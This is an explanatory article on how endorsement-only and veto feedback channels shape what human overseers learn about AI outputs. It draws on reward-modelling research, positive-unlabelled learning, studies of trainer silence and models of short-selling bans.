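# Endorsement and Veto Channels in Human Oversight of AI Outputs

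## What are endorsement and veto channels?

In human oversight of AI outputs, people called reviewers check what an AI system writes, recommends or proposes to do. The overseer, a person or organisation, collects their responses and uses them to train the system or to decide what it may do. Reviewers may be paid annotators, professional checkers, or users who click a button under a chatbot's answer. The channel through which they respond, such as a row of buttons, a rating scale or a comment box, affects what the overseer learns.

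An endorsement channel records only approval of an output or the choice of a favourite. Examples are a lone "like" button and an instruction to pick the better of two answers. A veto channel records a reviewer's judgement that an output should not be accepted, such as a rejection, a flag or a bet against it. Silence is the absence of any recorded response, whether the reviewer disapproved, was indifferent or never looked.

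### Four wrong replies

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to draft replies to its customers. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle. The shop's limit is 30 days, and the assistant drafts four replies that give the limit as 45 days, 60 days, 90 days and a year. The reviewer knows the policy, but her screen only lets her choose the best reply, so she picks 45 days, the smallest error. The record contains the question, the four replies and which one she chose. An overseer who reads it later cannot tell this case from one in which all four replies were correct and the reviewer chose the most polite one.

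Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which describes early work at OpenAI on training language models from human judgements. Paid labelers read a passage with four continuations or summaries and chose one by giving a number from 0 to 3, with no number for "none of these". The researchers offered four options rather than two to make better use of the time labelers spent reading the passage. They asked for a choice rather than a score because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale. But labelers often had to choose among samples that each had some defect, and decide which defect mattered least. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on these four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

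The same reviewer, with the same four replies, leaves a different record under each channel:

| Channel | What the reviewer does | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a favourite | Chooses the 45-day reply | The 45-day reply beat the other three |
| Thumbs up only | Presses nothing | Nothing, as if she had never opened the page |
| Thumbs up or down | Presses "down" four times | Four rejections, without reasons or an order |
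| Flag with a reason | Flags each reply and writes "the limit is 30 days" | Four rejections and the correct fact |
| Bet against | Stakes money that each reply is wrong | Four rejections, with stakes that hint at how sure she is |

Someone has to settle the bet later by looking up the shop's policy. The thumbs-down record also loses the reviewer's view that 45 days is the least bad answer. Neither the rejections nor the ranking can be recovered from the other.

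The difference between comparison and acceptability matters in practice. A comparison judges one output to be better than another, while acceptability is whether an output meets the standard for use, regardless of the alternatives. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Of about 1.8 million blind votes between May 2023 and August 2024, 17.0% were "both are bad". If the site had offered only the two "better" buttons, those voters would have had to pick a winner or leave without voting.

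Chen and colleagues describe the vote with a simple model. If the voter perceives the answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and will accept nothing below a threshold $r$, the vote is "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

The choice of a winner depends on which of $q_a$ and $q_b$ is larger, not on $r$. To see whether the two kinds of verdict change together, the researchers followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share did not change, so a record of only those votes would not have shown that voters were growing more dissatisfied.

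That result is also evidence against taking rejections at face value, because a rejection in 2024 meant something different from one in 2023 even though the models had not changed. Voters may have raised their standards or read more closely, and the data are not enough to tell which. Chen and colleagues were able to remove most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models over the same months. They suggest that platforms ask voters for both a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability in every comparison.

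### Four ways in which channels differ

The most obvious difference between channels is whether they accept approval, rejection, or both. A "like" button or a "report" button accepts only one.

Channels also differ in whether the judgement is absolute or relative. A thumbs-down is absolute because it applies to one output on its own, while a favourite is relative. Arena's fourth button gives an absolute verdict on two outputs at once. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency. However, each comparison conveys little information. An absolute judgement can carry more detail, but the reviewer has to keep her standard steady without a second output to compare against.

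A reviewer's response can be advisory or binding. An advisory rejection informs a decision-maker, who may overrule it, while a binding veto blocks the output by itself. The reject button may look the same in both cases, so the reviewer may not know whether her rejection is binding.

Finally, channels differ in how much effort or money a response requires from the reviewer. A click takes almost no effort, a written reason takes a minute or two, and a bet loses money if the reviewer is wrong. These differences affect how an overseer should interpret the response. When thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are optional, users may give them only when they feel strongly, so Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, advise taking into account how often a given user rates anything.

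Metz and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a standard taxonomy of human feedback. From a survey of 141 papers, they drew nine dimensions, including whether feedback is absolute or relative and whether the person volunteers it or is asked for it. They treat effort separately, as one of seven measures of feedback quality. None of the nine dimensions concerns whether a response blocks anything. This follows from their definition of feedback as something an algorithm translates into a value that a model can learn from, whereas someone who presses a stop button may not be trying to teach the model anything.

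### Informing and blocking

People can use a veto to inform the overseer that an output is bad, to stop the output from going any further, or both. An accident during research by Ziegler and colleagues shows the difference. They had instructed labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. During one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever people rated worst. The error also reversed a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished.

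The labelers' disapproval was informative throughout, and the model learned very efficiently from it, but in the wrong direction. The labelers had no way to halt the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented the outcome. That is a reasonable guess, though nobody tested whether a labeler would have used it.

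A channel can also block behaviour without conveying much information. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss emergency stops, where a person halts a robot or other system partway through a task. A stop prevents the bad behaviour but gives only an indirect hint about what the system should have done. They class stops as a supplement to other feedback, too sparse to learn from alone.

In some projects, reviewers have a veto channel, but the overseer then discards some or all of the information it provides. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on pairs of AI responses from three to five annotators per pair. Annotators could choose "Neither response is valid", which the guidelines reserved for egregious failures. If even one annotator chose it, the team removed the pair from the dataset. Each annotator therefore had a binding veto, but a model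 trained on the published comparisons learns nothing from the rejections. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie when calculating the ranking.

Evidence about one job therefore does not carry over to the other. If a study finds that dislike clicks improve a video site's recommendations, it shows that dislikes provide useful information, but does not settle whether a single dislike should take a video down. Likewise, if stop cords prevent defects in a factory, blocking works there, but that is no reason to expect a model trained on records of the stops to improve.

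### How a judgement reaches an AI system

Human judgements affect AI systems by three main routes: training, filtering and permission.

Training usually goes through a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs. The whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. The language model writes four responses to each of many prompts, and reviewers pick the best of each four.
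2. The researchers train a reward model, which starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the response that people picked tends to score higher than the three they passed over.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original way of writing.
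4. In some runs, reviewers judge the new responses too, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the larger collection.

The reward model evaluates far more responses than people do. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on at most 60,000 human choices, then used it to score about two million responses. Its scores have no built-in pass mark, because training in step 2 depends only on how the four scores compare with one another. The researchers afterwards set the scale so that the original model's responses average zero. A score of zero therefore means that a response is typical of the original model, which may be good or bad.

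In the kettle case, training would raise the score of the 45-day reply relative to the other three. If the correct 30-day reply appears in other sets of four and reviewers pick it, the reward model can still learn that it is better than the 45-day reply. But if the assistant rarely or never produces the correct reply, nothing in the reviewers' picks marks 45 days as wrong.

Filtering screens a model's outputs without changing the model. An overseer might have a reward model or a human checker look at several drafts before any reaches the customer. If the rule is "send the best of the four", the customer always gets a reply, and here it would be the 45-day reply. Adding "if it is good enough" allows the overseer to send nothing, but the overseer needs some measure of acceptability to apply that condition, and a reward model trained on favourites does not provide one.

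Permission applies to agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files or issuing payments. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause before each consequential action until a person confirms it. It may act and then present the result for inspection before continuing. Or it may run by itself and stop only at signs of risk, such as an irreversible action.

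The effect of a reviewer's silence depends on the arrangement. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces a scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out if there is no veto. If the shop's assistant proposes a refund while the reviewer is at lunch, the approval rule delays the refund until she returns and approves it, while the timed veto lets the customer have the money before she gets back.

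A single approval may also cover more than the reviewer has seen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes questions on whether a user approves once or for all later actions, and whether the user can revoke the approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a user who approves consequential actions from one who observes and can intervene only with an emergency off switch. It lists preventing disengagement and "meaningless approvals" by the approving user as an open problem. A reviewer who approves everything by reflex does not block any actions or give the overseer any information.

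### The claim and its rival

The disputed claim is that oversight by approval alone loses information. The opposing claim is that a careful overseer can infer rejections from the absence of approval, so a separate veto channel adds little except extra work.

The question is whether an overseer who sees only approvals can work out which outputs the reviewers would have rejected, about as accurately as if they had been able to reject them. She can if the reviewers read every reply and give a thumbs-up to every acceptable one, because each missing thumbs-up then amounts to a rejection. The inference is less reliable when some reviewers skip replies or approve only replies they especially like, and how much less depends on what the overseer knows about their habits.

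The meaning of a reviewer's silence also depends on which responses she can give. Metz and colleagues note that an overseer can interpret a lack of response as agreement. That is sensible if the reviewer could have objected, but if she could only give a thumbs-up, silence is more likely to mean disapproval. A reviewer who must pick a favourite before moving on cannot stay silent, so the overseer has only indirect signs to go on, such as how long the choice took or how often reviewers disagreed.

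Even if an overseer could perfectly infer disapproval from silence, that would only provide information, whereas a veto can also stop the output. An overseer who notices next week that nobody approved the 45-day reply has learned something useful, but the customer may already be planning to return the kettle on day 40.

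## What is lost when reviewers can only approve or stay silent?

When reviewers can only approve, an overseer has to look for bad outputs among the ones that drew no response. How well that works depends mainly on how many outputs the reviewers looked at.

### A thousand replies

Suppose the shop's assistant drafts 1,000 replies, of which 200 are bad. The reviewer has only a thumbs-up button and has time to look at half of the replies, which she picks without regard to quality. She approves 90% of the good replies she looks at and 10% of the bad ones.

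| What happened to the reply | Good | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looked and approved | 360 | 10 | 3% |
| She looked and did not approve | 40 | 90 | 69% |
| She never looked | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The thumbs-up record merges the bottom two rows into 630 silent replies, of which 190, or 30%, are bad. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure. Write $b$ for the share of outputs that are bad, $\ell$ for the share the reviewer looks at, and $a_g$ and $a_b$ for her approval rates on good and bad outputs. Then

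$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{b(1-\ell a_b)}{b(1-\ell a_b) + (1-b)(1-\ell a_g)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.55} \approx 0.30.$$

The overseer already knew that 20% of all replies were bad, so silence has not told her much.

Suppose the reviewer also has a reject button and presses it whenever she looks at a reply and does not approve it. Her judgement is the same as before, but the record now separates 130 rejected replies, 69% of them bad, from 500 unseen ones, 20% of them bad. If the overseer can have a colleague recheck 130 replies, choosing the rejected ones turns up 90 bad replies, while choosing 130 at random from all 630 replies she did not approve would turn up about 39.

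This advantage disappears if the reviewer looks at everything. She then leaves 80 good replies and 180 bad ones unapproved, so 69% of the unapproved replies are bad, the same as with a reject button. If she looks at only one reply in ten, 21% of the unapproved replies are bad, which is close to the overall rate. The loss therefore comes from silence meaning either disapproval or inattention.

A reject button undoes the mixing only if people use it, and users of recommender systems rarely press dislike buttons. If the shop's reviewer rejects one in ten of the replies she disapproves of, the overseer gets 13 rejections and 617 replies with no verdict, of which 29% are bad.

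The overseer could instead log which replies the reviewer opened. A perfect log would split the silent replies into the same groups of 130 and 500 with no extra work from the reviewer. Real logs are less accurate because a reviewer can open a reply without reading it. Suppose the reviewer also opened 200 of the "unseen" replies while she was on the phone. The log would then show 330 replies that she opened and did not approve, of which 39% are bad, compared with 69% of the original 130. The example also assumes that the reviewer reaches a verdict on every reply she reads, but a real reviewer may have no opinion on some of them. A log can therefore replace part of the information from a veto channel, but it cannot record why the reviewer objected or stop a reply from going out.

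### Learning from approvals alone

Machine learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled examples. A program has to learn to tell good items from bad, but its training data consist of some items marked good and many unmarked items of both kinds. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives the example of "liking" a product on a social network, where users have no way to record a negative.

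A central result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, who were trying to extend a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The database listed proteins that belonged, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that do not. In terms of human oversight, let $x$ stand for an output's observable features, $y=1$ mean that it is good and $s=1$ mean that a reviewer approved it. Elkan and Noto make two assumptions. Bad outputs never receive approval, and every good output has the same chance $c$ of receiving it, whatever its features. It follows that

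$$P(s=1 \mid x) = P(y=1 \mid x)\,P(s=1 \mid y=1, x) = c\,P(y=1 \mid x).$$

An ordinary classifier that treats silence as a negative learns the chance that an output is approved. This is a constant times the chance that the output is good, so both rank outputs in the same order. An overseer who only wants to know which of several replies is most likely to be good can use the classifier as it is.

Someone who trains a classifier to predict approval cannot use it to decide which replies are acceptable unless she knows $c$, the share of good replies that reviewers approve. Say the classifier gives a reply a 30% chance of approval. If reviewers approve 30% of good replies, this one is certainly good. If they approve 60%, it is as likely to be bad as good. A reward model trained on favourites has a similar limitation.

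Elkan and Noto show that $c$, the fraction of good replies that get approved, can sometimes be estimated. If the overseer could find some replies that were certainly good, the approval rate among them would be $c$. Their preferred method uses the approved replies as the good ones and averages the classifier's predicted probabilities of approval over them. On artificial data where the true value was 0.2, this gave 0.193 from only 20 approved items.

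However, the method requires that the features of an approved item leave no doubt that it is good. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the usual form of this condition, separability, and notes that it fails when the features do not contain enough information to determine the class. In the shop example, a classifier that cannot tell the 1,000 replies apart would give each a 37% chance of approval, because the reviewer approved 370. The average over the approved replies would also be 37%, so the method would set $c$ at 0.37 and give every reply a 100% chance of being good, although 200 are bad.

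The shop's reviewer also sometimes approves bad replies, contrary to the rule that bad outputs never receive approval. Her chance of approving a reply is 5% plus 40% of the chance that the reply is good. Her approval rates still rank replies correctly, but the overseer doesn't know the 5% or the 40%, and now needs both to tell which replies are acceptable.

### When attention depends on the output

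Even the ranking is reliable only if all good outputs are equally likely to be approved, and they aren't if reviewers look at some kinds more than others. Suppose reviewers read 80% of short replies and 20% of long ones, and approve every good reply they read and no others. If 60% of short replies and 90% of long replies are good, reviewers will approve 48% of the short ones and only 18% of the long ones. An overseer who ranks by approvals would wrongly conclude that the short replies are better.

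Bekker and Davis's 2018 survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gives two everyday examples. Whether someone clicks on a search advertisement depends on where it appears on the page. Medical records list a disease only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends on how severe her symptoms are and on her socioeconomic status.

Some kinds of uneven attention don't change the ranking. Bekker and Davis show that the order stays the same if an item's chance of being labeled rises with how clearly good it is. Attention distorts the ranking when it depends on something other than quality, such as length or position.

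The remedy is to replace the single constant $c$ with a separate rate for each kind of output. Dividing 48% by 80% and 18% by 20% recovers the true figures of 60% and 90%. According to Bekker and Davis, a learner that knows how items were selected for labelling can correct for the bias in this way. This is the best theoretical case for logging attention, although it concerns labelling in general and does not test logs of what reviewers read. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) also provides some evidence that allowing for biased selection improves classifiers when nobody knows the exact mechanism.

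Without a log, the overseer has to separate attention from quality using only the approvals. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when this is possible for search engines, where the chance of a click is the chance that the user notices a result times the chance that it is relevant. Suppose the shop's screen always lists replies about opening hours at the top, where 45% are approved, and replies about refunds at the bottom, where 15% are approved. The refund replies may be worse, or the reviewer may seldom scroll down, and no amount of data collected this way can show which.

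If the shop moves one refund reply to the top and its approval rate there is also 45%, position was the cause. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their graph, each dot is a condition of attention, such as a position on the screen, and a line joins two dots if the same item has appeared under both conditions. The data determine relative quality if and only if the dots form one connected network. If they don't, swapping a few items between positions can connect them. Even then, the overseer learns quality only up to an unknown multiplier, so she can rank outputs but still cannot tell where acceptable quality begins.

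The most recent work applies these ideas to language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they like it. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model while estimating how likely each response was to prompt any action. It treats an uncopied response as a mixture of three cases: a user who liked it but was not inclined to copy, one who disliked it and would have copied a better one, and one who disliked it and would not have copied anything.

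A reward model that counts every silence as dislike explained 55% of the variation in the true ratings on a safety dataset, and ImplicitRM raised this to 79%. On UltraFeedback, a more general dataset, ImplicitRM raised it from 15% to 52%. The advantage depended heavily on how often satisfied users gave approval. The gap on UltraFeedback was about 65 percentage points when 10% of them did and about 10 points when 90% did. As in the shop example, silence is easier to interpret when few approvals are missing.

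However, the silence in these experiments was simulated. Wang and colleagues took datasets with explicit ratings and hid many of the ratings at rates they chose. They prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the hidden cases are correct, but those estimates are hard to get right. ImplicitRM infers both quality and the tendency to act from the same text, and the result on search engines implies that approvals alone cannot separate the two without further assumptions. The good scores show that ImplicitRM's assumptions suited the simulated users, but real users may behave differently.

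### Silence as a choice

So far silence has been a gap in the data. It can also be something a person decides on. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a robot should interpret any human response as a choice from a set of options, where people tend to choose options with better results. If $C$ is the set of options, $\psi(c)$ is what the robot does as a result of option $c$, and $r$ measures how good the person considers that behaviour, the chance that she chooses $c$ is

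$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}.$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the reviewer picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she always chooses the best.

A person overseeing a robot with an off switch can press the switch or do nothing, and doing nothing lets the robot carry on. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and carrying on is either two units better or two units worse than stopping. A person who is watching leaves the robot alone 88% of the time if carrying on is better and 12% if it is worse, so her silence multiplies the odds that the robot is behaving well by about seven. If she watches only half the time, the figures become 94% and 56%, and her silence multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

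A robot that learns from a person's choices has to know what her options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that get this wrong, for instance by assuming that a person could do something she could not, or that she considered options she never noticed. A learner can easily detect the mistake when she does something it thought impossible. But silence is nearly always possible, so a learner can't detect the mistake from silence. An overseer who wrongly believes that reviewers had a reject button may take their silence for consent and never find out. Similarly, traders who try to infer bad news when no one trades need to know who was free to sell.

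When people have several channels, their choice of channel, which Jeon and colleagues call "meta-choice", is itself evidence. If someone switches a robot off when she could have nudged it onto a different path, that suggests no available nudge would have helped. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the simulated person switched the robot off. A robot that considered her choice of channel became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch-off. In another layout, she corrected the robot instead of switching it off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

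Inferring what a person wants from her choice of channel can mislead the robot. When the simulated person chose channels at random but the robot assumed she had chosen carefully, its beliefs went badly wrong and its later decisions were worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who choose channels poorly. They also point out that people may avoid a channel because it takes effort. In the shop, a reviewer who rejects a reply instead of editing it may think it is beyond repair, or she may not want to spend time on it.

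### How trainers use silence

Experiments with human trainers show that people differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers to teach a cartoon dog to chase away rats. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers counted a trainer as "reward-focused" if she responded to more than half of the correct moves but fewer than half of the incorrect ones. Of 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused and 93 were balanced, with frequent responses to both kinds of move. Only six showed the opposite pattern, in which trainers mostly punished mistakes and did nothing after correct moves.

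Silence suggests a mistake when a trainer mainly gives rewards, but success when the trainer mainly punishes. How common each style is depends on who is training. Loftin and colleagues recruited many volunteers who had trained dogs, and common advice in dog training is to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Among paid workers recruited online, 85% of sessions with the same cartoon dog were balanced between reward and punishment.

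Loftin and colleagues then built a learner that works out each trainer's habits during training. Once explicit responses have shown the right move in some situations, the learner checks whether the trainer tended to be silent after right moves or wrong ones, and uses that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. With real trainers, it learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. In simulations with a reward-focused trainer, it needed 69 steps to identify the task, while a learner that ignored silence needed about 153. A learner that assumed the opposite habit failed to learn the task in most runs.

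These results are the best evidence that an overseer can infer disapproval from silence, but the conditions were favourable. Each situation had only one right move, so learning it also showed which moves were wrong, and trainers watched one simple animation. A reviewer of written replies faces many acceptable answers and many kinds of error.

Trainers' habits can also change during a session. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy of giving less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. One of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers did roughly this, rewarding every correct move at first and only some later. Silence after a correct move then becomes more common as the dog improves, and a learner that still treats silence as criticism may abandon what it has learned.

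An overseer might try to settle what silence means by telling reviewers how it will be interpreted. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 people who judged Pac-Man's moves as correct or bad. Before they were told anything about silence, they stayed silent 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as a sign it could have done better. On one of the two boards, a learner averaged 354 points without a teacher and 413 with the uninstructed judgements. Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the average to 371, while the opposite instruction barely changed it, at 410.

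Counting silence as approval worked better than counting it as disapproval, even for the people who had heard that silence would count against Pac-Man. This was partly because most of the recorded moves were sensible. Simply marking every move "good" produced better learning than marking every move "bad". Similarly, 70% of the replies the shop's overseer passes over in silence are good. If she treated silence as rejection, she would throw out 440 good replies to get rid of 190 bad ones.

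## What does research on short selling show about excluding pessimists?

An overseer who sees only approvals has to infer disapproval from silence, and traders in share markets are sometimes in the same position. Anyone with money can back a company by buying its shares, and anyone who owns shares can sell them, but someone who owns none and thinks they are overpriced can act on that opinion only by short selling. Regulators have sometimes banned short selling, so economists can compare markets with and without it.

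Suppose a share trades at 10 dollars and a trader expects it to fall. She borrows a share from its owner for a fee, sells it for 10 dollars, and later buys one back to return. She makes 4 dollars minus the fee if the price has dropped to 6 dollars by then, and loses 5 dollars plus the fee if it has risen to 15 dollars. In human oversight terms, she has used a veto channel, because she has staked money on the share being worth less than its price. Her rejection is advisory, since anyone who disagrees can still buy.

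Many investors never sell short, even when the law lets them. *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints* (Bai, Chang and Wang, 2006) cites evidence that about 70% of mutual funds tell the US regulator they are not allowed to sell short.

### Ten investors and one share

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that keeping pessimists out of a market makes shares too expensive. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) restates the argument with a small model. It requires that investors disagree about what a share is worth and that those who think it is overpriced cannot short it.

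If ten investors value a company's only share at 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on up to 10, and nobody can short it, the share goes to the investor who values it at 10. The price will be between 9 and 10 dollars, because at least two people would want the share at any price below 9. The eight lowest valuations could all drop to zero without changing the price. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarises Miller's view as being that the price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority.

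If each investor can now short at most one share, the price falls from the top of the range of opinion to 5 dollars, just below the middle. At that price, the five investors who value the share at 6 dollars or more each want to hold one. The four who value it at 4 or less each borrow one and sell it, and the investor who values it at exactly 5 does nothing. The five buyers hold the original share and the four that short sellers sold, so supply equals demand.

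The size of the distortion depends on how much people disagree. If the ten valuations ran only from $5.00 to $5.90, in 10-cent steps, the price would be between $5.80 and $5.90 without short selling and $5.40 with it.

Investors in this example want one whole share or none. Scheinkman and Xiong also work out the price when investors dislike risk and buy more of an asset the more underpriced they think it is. Their investors' estimates spread evenly from $\mu-\kappa$ to $\mu+\kappa$, so $\kappa$ measures disagreement. Write $R$ for the discount that investors require for bearing the asset's risk. With free short selling the price is $\mu - R$. Without short selling it is

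$$p = \begin{cases} \mu - R & \text{if } \kappa < R,\\ \mu + \kappa - 2\sqrt{\kappa R} & \text{if } \kappa \ge R. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 100 and $R$ is 4, so the price with short selling is 96. If $\kappa$ is 3, a ban on short selling changes nothing, because even the most pessimistic investor values the asset at 97 and wants to buy a little. A ban raises the price to 97 if $\kappa$ is 9 and to 105 if $\kappa$ is 25. Excluding pessimists matters only if some investors are pessimistic enough that they would have sold short. By the same reasoning, an overseer loses nothing by leaving out a reject button that no reviewer would have pressed.

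A ban on short selling can even push a share's price above what any investor thinks it is worth, as Scheinkman and Xiong explain using a 1978 model by Harrison and Kreps. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth 8 dollars today. They expect to disagree about tomorrow's news, after which one group will value the share at 10 dollars and the other at 6, and each group is equally likely to be the higher one. Whoever owns the share tomorrow can sell it for 10, so buyers will pay up to 10 today even though nobody thinks the share is worth more than 8. Reviewers do not approve an output in order to resell it, so this effect has no counterpart in human oversight.

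### A referendum without a "no"

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, argued that Miller's conclusion does not follow if investors take the restriction into account. They compare the market to a referendum. Suppose 40 people support a proposal and 60 oppose it. The proposal fails if it needs more yes votes than no votes. If people can only vote yes or abstain, it passes 40 to 0 under the same rule, as almost any proposal would. But if the organisers require 51 yes votes, it fails again. The result is biased only if the organisers change the ballot without changing the rule for passing.

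The new rule depends on turnout. Thirty yes votes could come from 50 people if 60% are in favour, or from 75 people if 40% are. As with the shop's unread replies, an overseer cannot choose the right threshold without knowing how many people looked.

Diamond and Verrecchia argue that traders in a market change the rule for passing themselves, without any announcement, by bidding less once they know that pessimists are missing. Miller's argument assumes that each investor sticks to her own valuation whatever the others do. That makes sense if investors differ in taste, as when ten people bid for a painting to hang at home. The person who likes it most has no reason to lower her bid when others find it ugly. The assumption makes less sense if investors differ in information, as when ten people bid for a sealed box of coins that each has briefly lifted. The highest bidder should suspect that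 she has overestimated the weight, and she should be more suspicious if people who thought the box was light had no way to say so.

### When nobody trades

Diamond and Verrecchia's model shows how this adjustment works. A share will be worth either one dollar or nothing, with equal odds, so the price starts at $0.50. In each short period, at most one potential trader arrives. Informed traders know what the share is worth, while uninformed traders know only what is public and want to buy or sell for private reasons, such as a sudden need for cash. Dealers cannot tell them apart. Competition between dealers keeps the price equal to the share's expected value, given everything that has happened so far.

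Suppose a trader arrives in 80% of periods, half of all traders are informed, half already own the share, and short selling is illegal. One period can then go as follows:

| What the dealer sees | Chance if the share is worth one dollar | Chance if it is worth nothing | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Someone sells | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| No trade | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

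There are three possible reasons for no trade. In 20% of periods nobody arrives. In another 10%, an uninformed trader wants to sell but has no share. If the share is worthless, there is a further 20% in which an informed trader without a share would like to short it and cannot. Silence is therefore more likely when the news is bad, and Bayes' rule gives the new price:

$$P(\text{worth one} \mid \text{no trade}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.375.$$

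The price falls by a quarter although nobody has traded. Purchases occur in 40% of periods, sales in 20% and no trade in 40%, so the average price after one period is $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.50$. This equals the share's average value, so the ban has not made it too expensive.

Dealers who forgot about the ban would assume that every trader who arrived could trade, so they would take a period without trades to mean only that nobody had come. They would leave the price at 0.50 after such a period, and the average price would be 0.55. The overpricing that Miller predicted appears when dealers fail to account for the ban in this way.

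Dealers learn bad news more slowly under a ban on short selling, even if they allow for the ban. When short selling is legal, someone sells a worthless share in 60% of periods. Under the ban, this falls to 30%, and dealers can't tell the missing sales from periods when nobody came. A single sale lowers the price from 0.50 to 0.25, while two consecutive periods without a trade lower it to 0.26. The ban delays good news less, because someone still buys a valuable share in 60% of periods. Diamond and Verrecchia prove that a ban slows the price's approach to the true value for both good and bad news, and relatively more for bad news.

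### Bans and costs

A cost on short selling can have the opposite effect from a ban. Suppose traders may short a share but have to wait for the money from the sale. Uninformed traders who need cash today then have no reason to short, while informed traders can wait, so they still short worthless shares. With the same numbers, silence is now equally likely whether the share is good or bad, so it leaves the price at 0.50. A sale now lowers the price to 0.17, much further than before, because it occurs in 10% of periods if the share is worth one dollar and 50% if it is worthless.

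The arrangements are easier to compare when the price is measured in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the share is worth one dollar. On this scale, each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the price. The last two columns of the table give the average movement per period towards the truth, with free short selling set at 100.

| Arrangement | Price after a sale | Price after no trade | Speed if the news is bad | Speed if the news is good |
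|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short selling is free | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban, and dealers allow for it | 0.25 | 0.375 | 83 | 90 |
| Ban, and dealers ignore it | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 | 125 |
| Cost that deters only the uninformed | 0.17 | 0.50 | 133 | 113 |

In this example, dealers who interpret silence correctly lose about a sixth of their speed in learning bad news, while dealers who ignore the ban lose three quarters. The example makes silence easy to interpret, because dealers know exactly how often traders arrive and how many of them own shares.

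The bottom row suggests that a little friction in a veto channel could improve it. A shop that asks reviewers to write a reason with each flag may put off careless reviewers more than the one who knows the returns policy. Diamond and Verrecchia doubt that this effect is common in markets. Real costs also deter traders with mildly bad news, who profit only if the price falls by more than the cost. And if few people short shares just to raise cash, a cost drives away few uninformed traders. They therefore expect more expensive short selling to usually make prices adjust to news more slowly.

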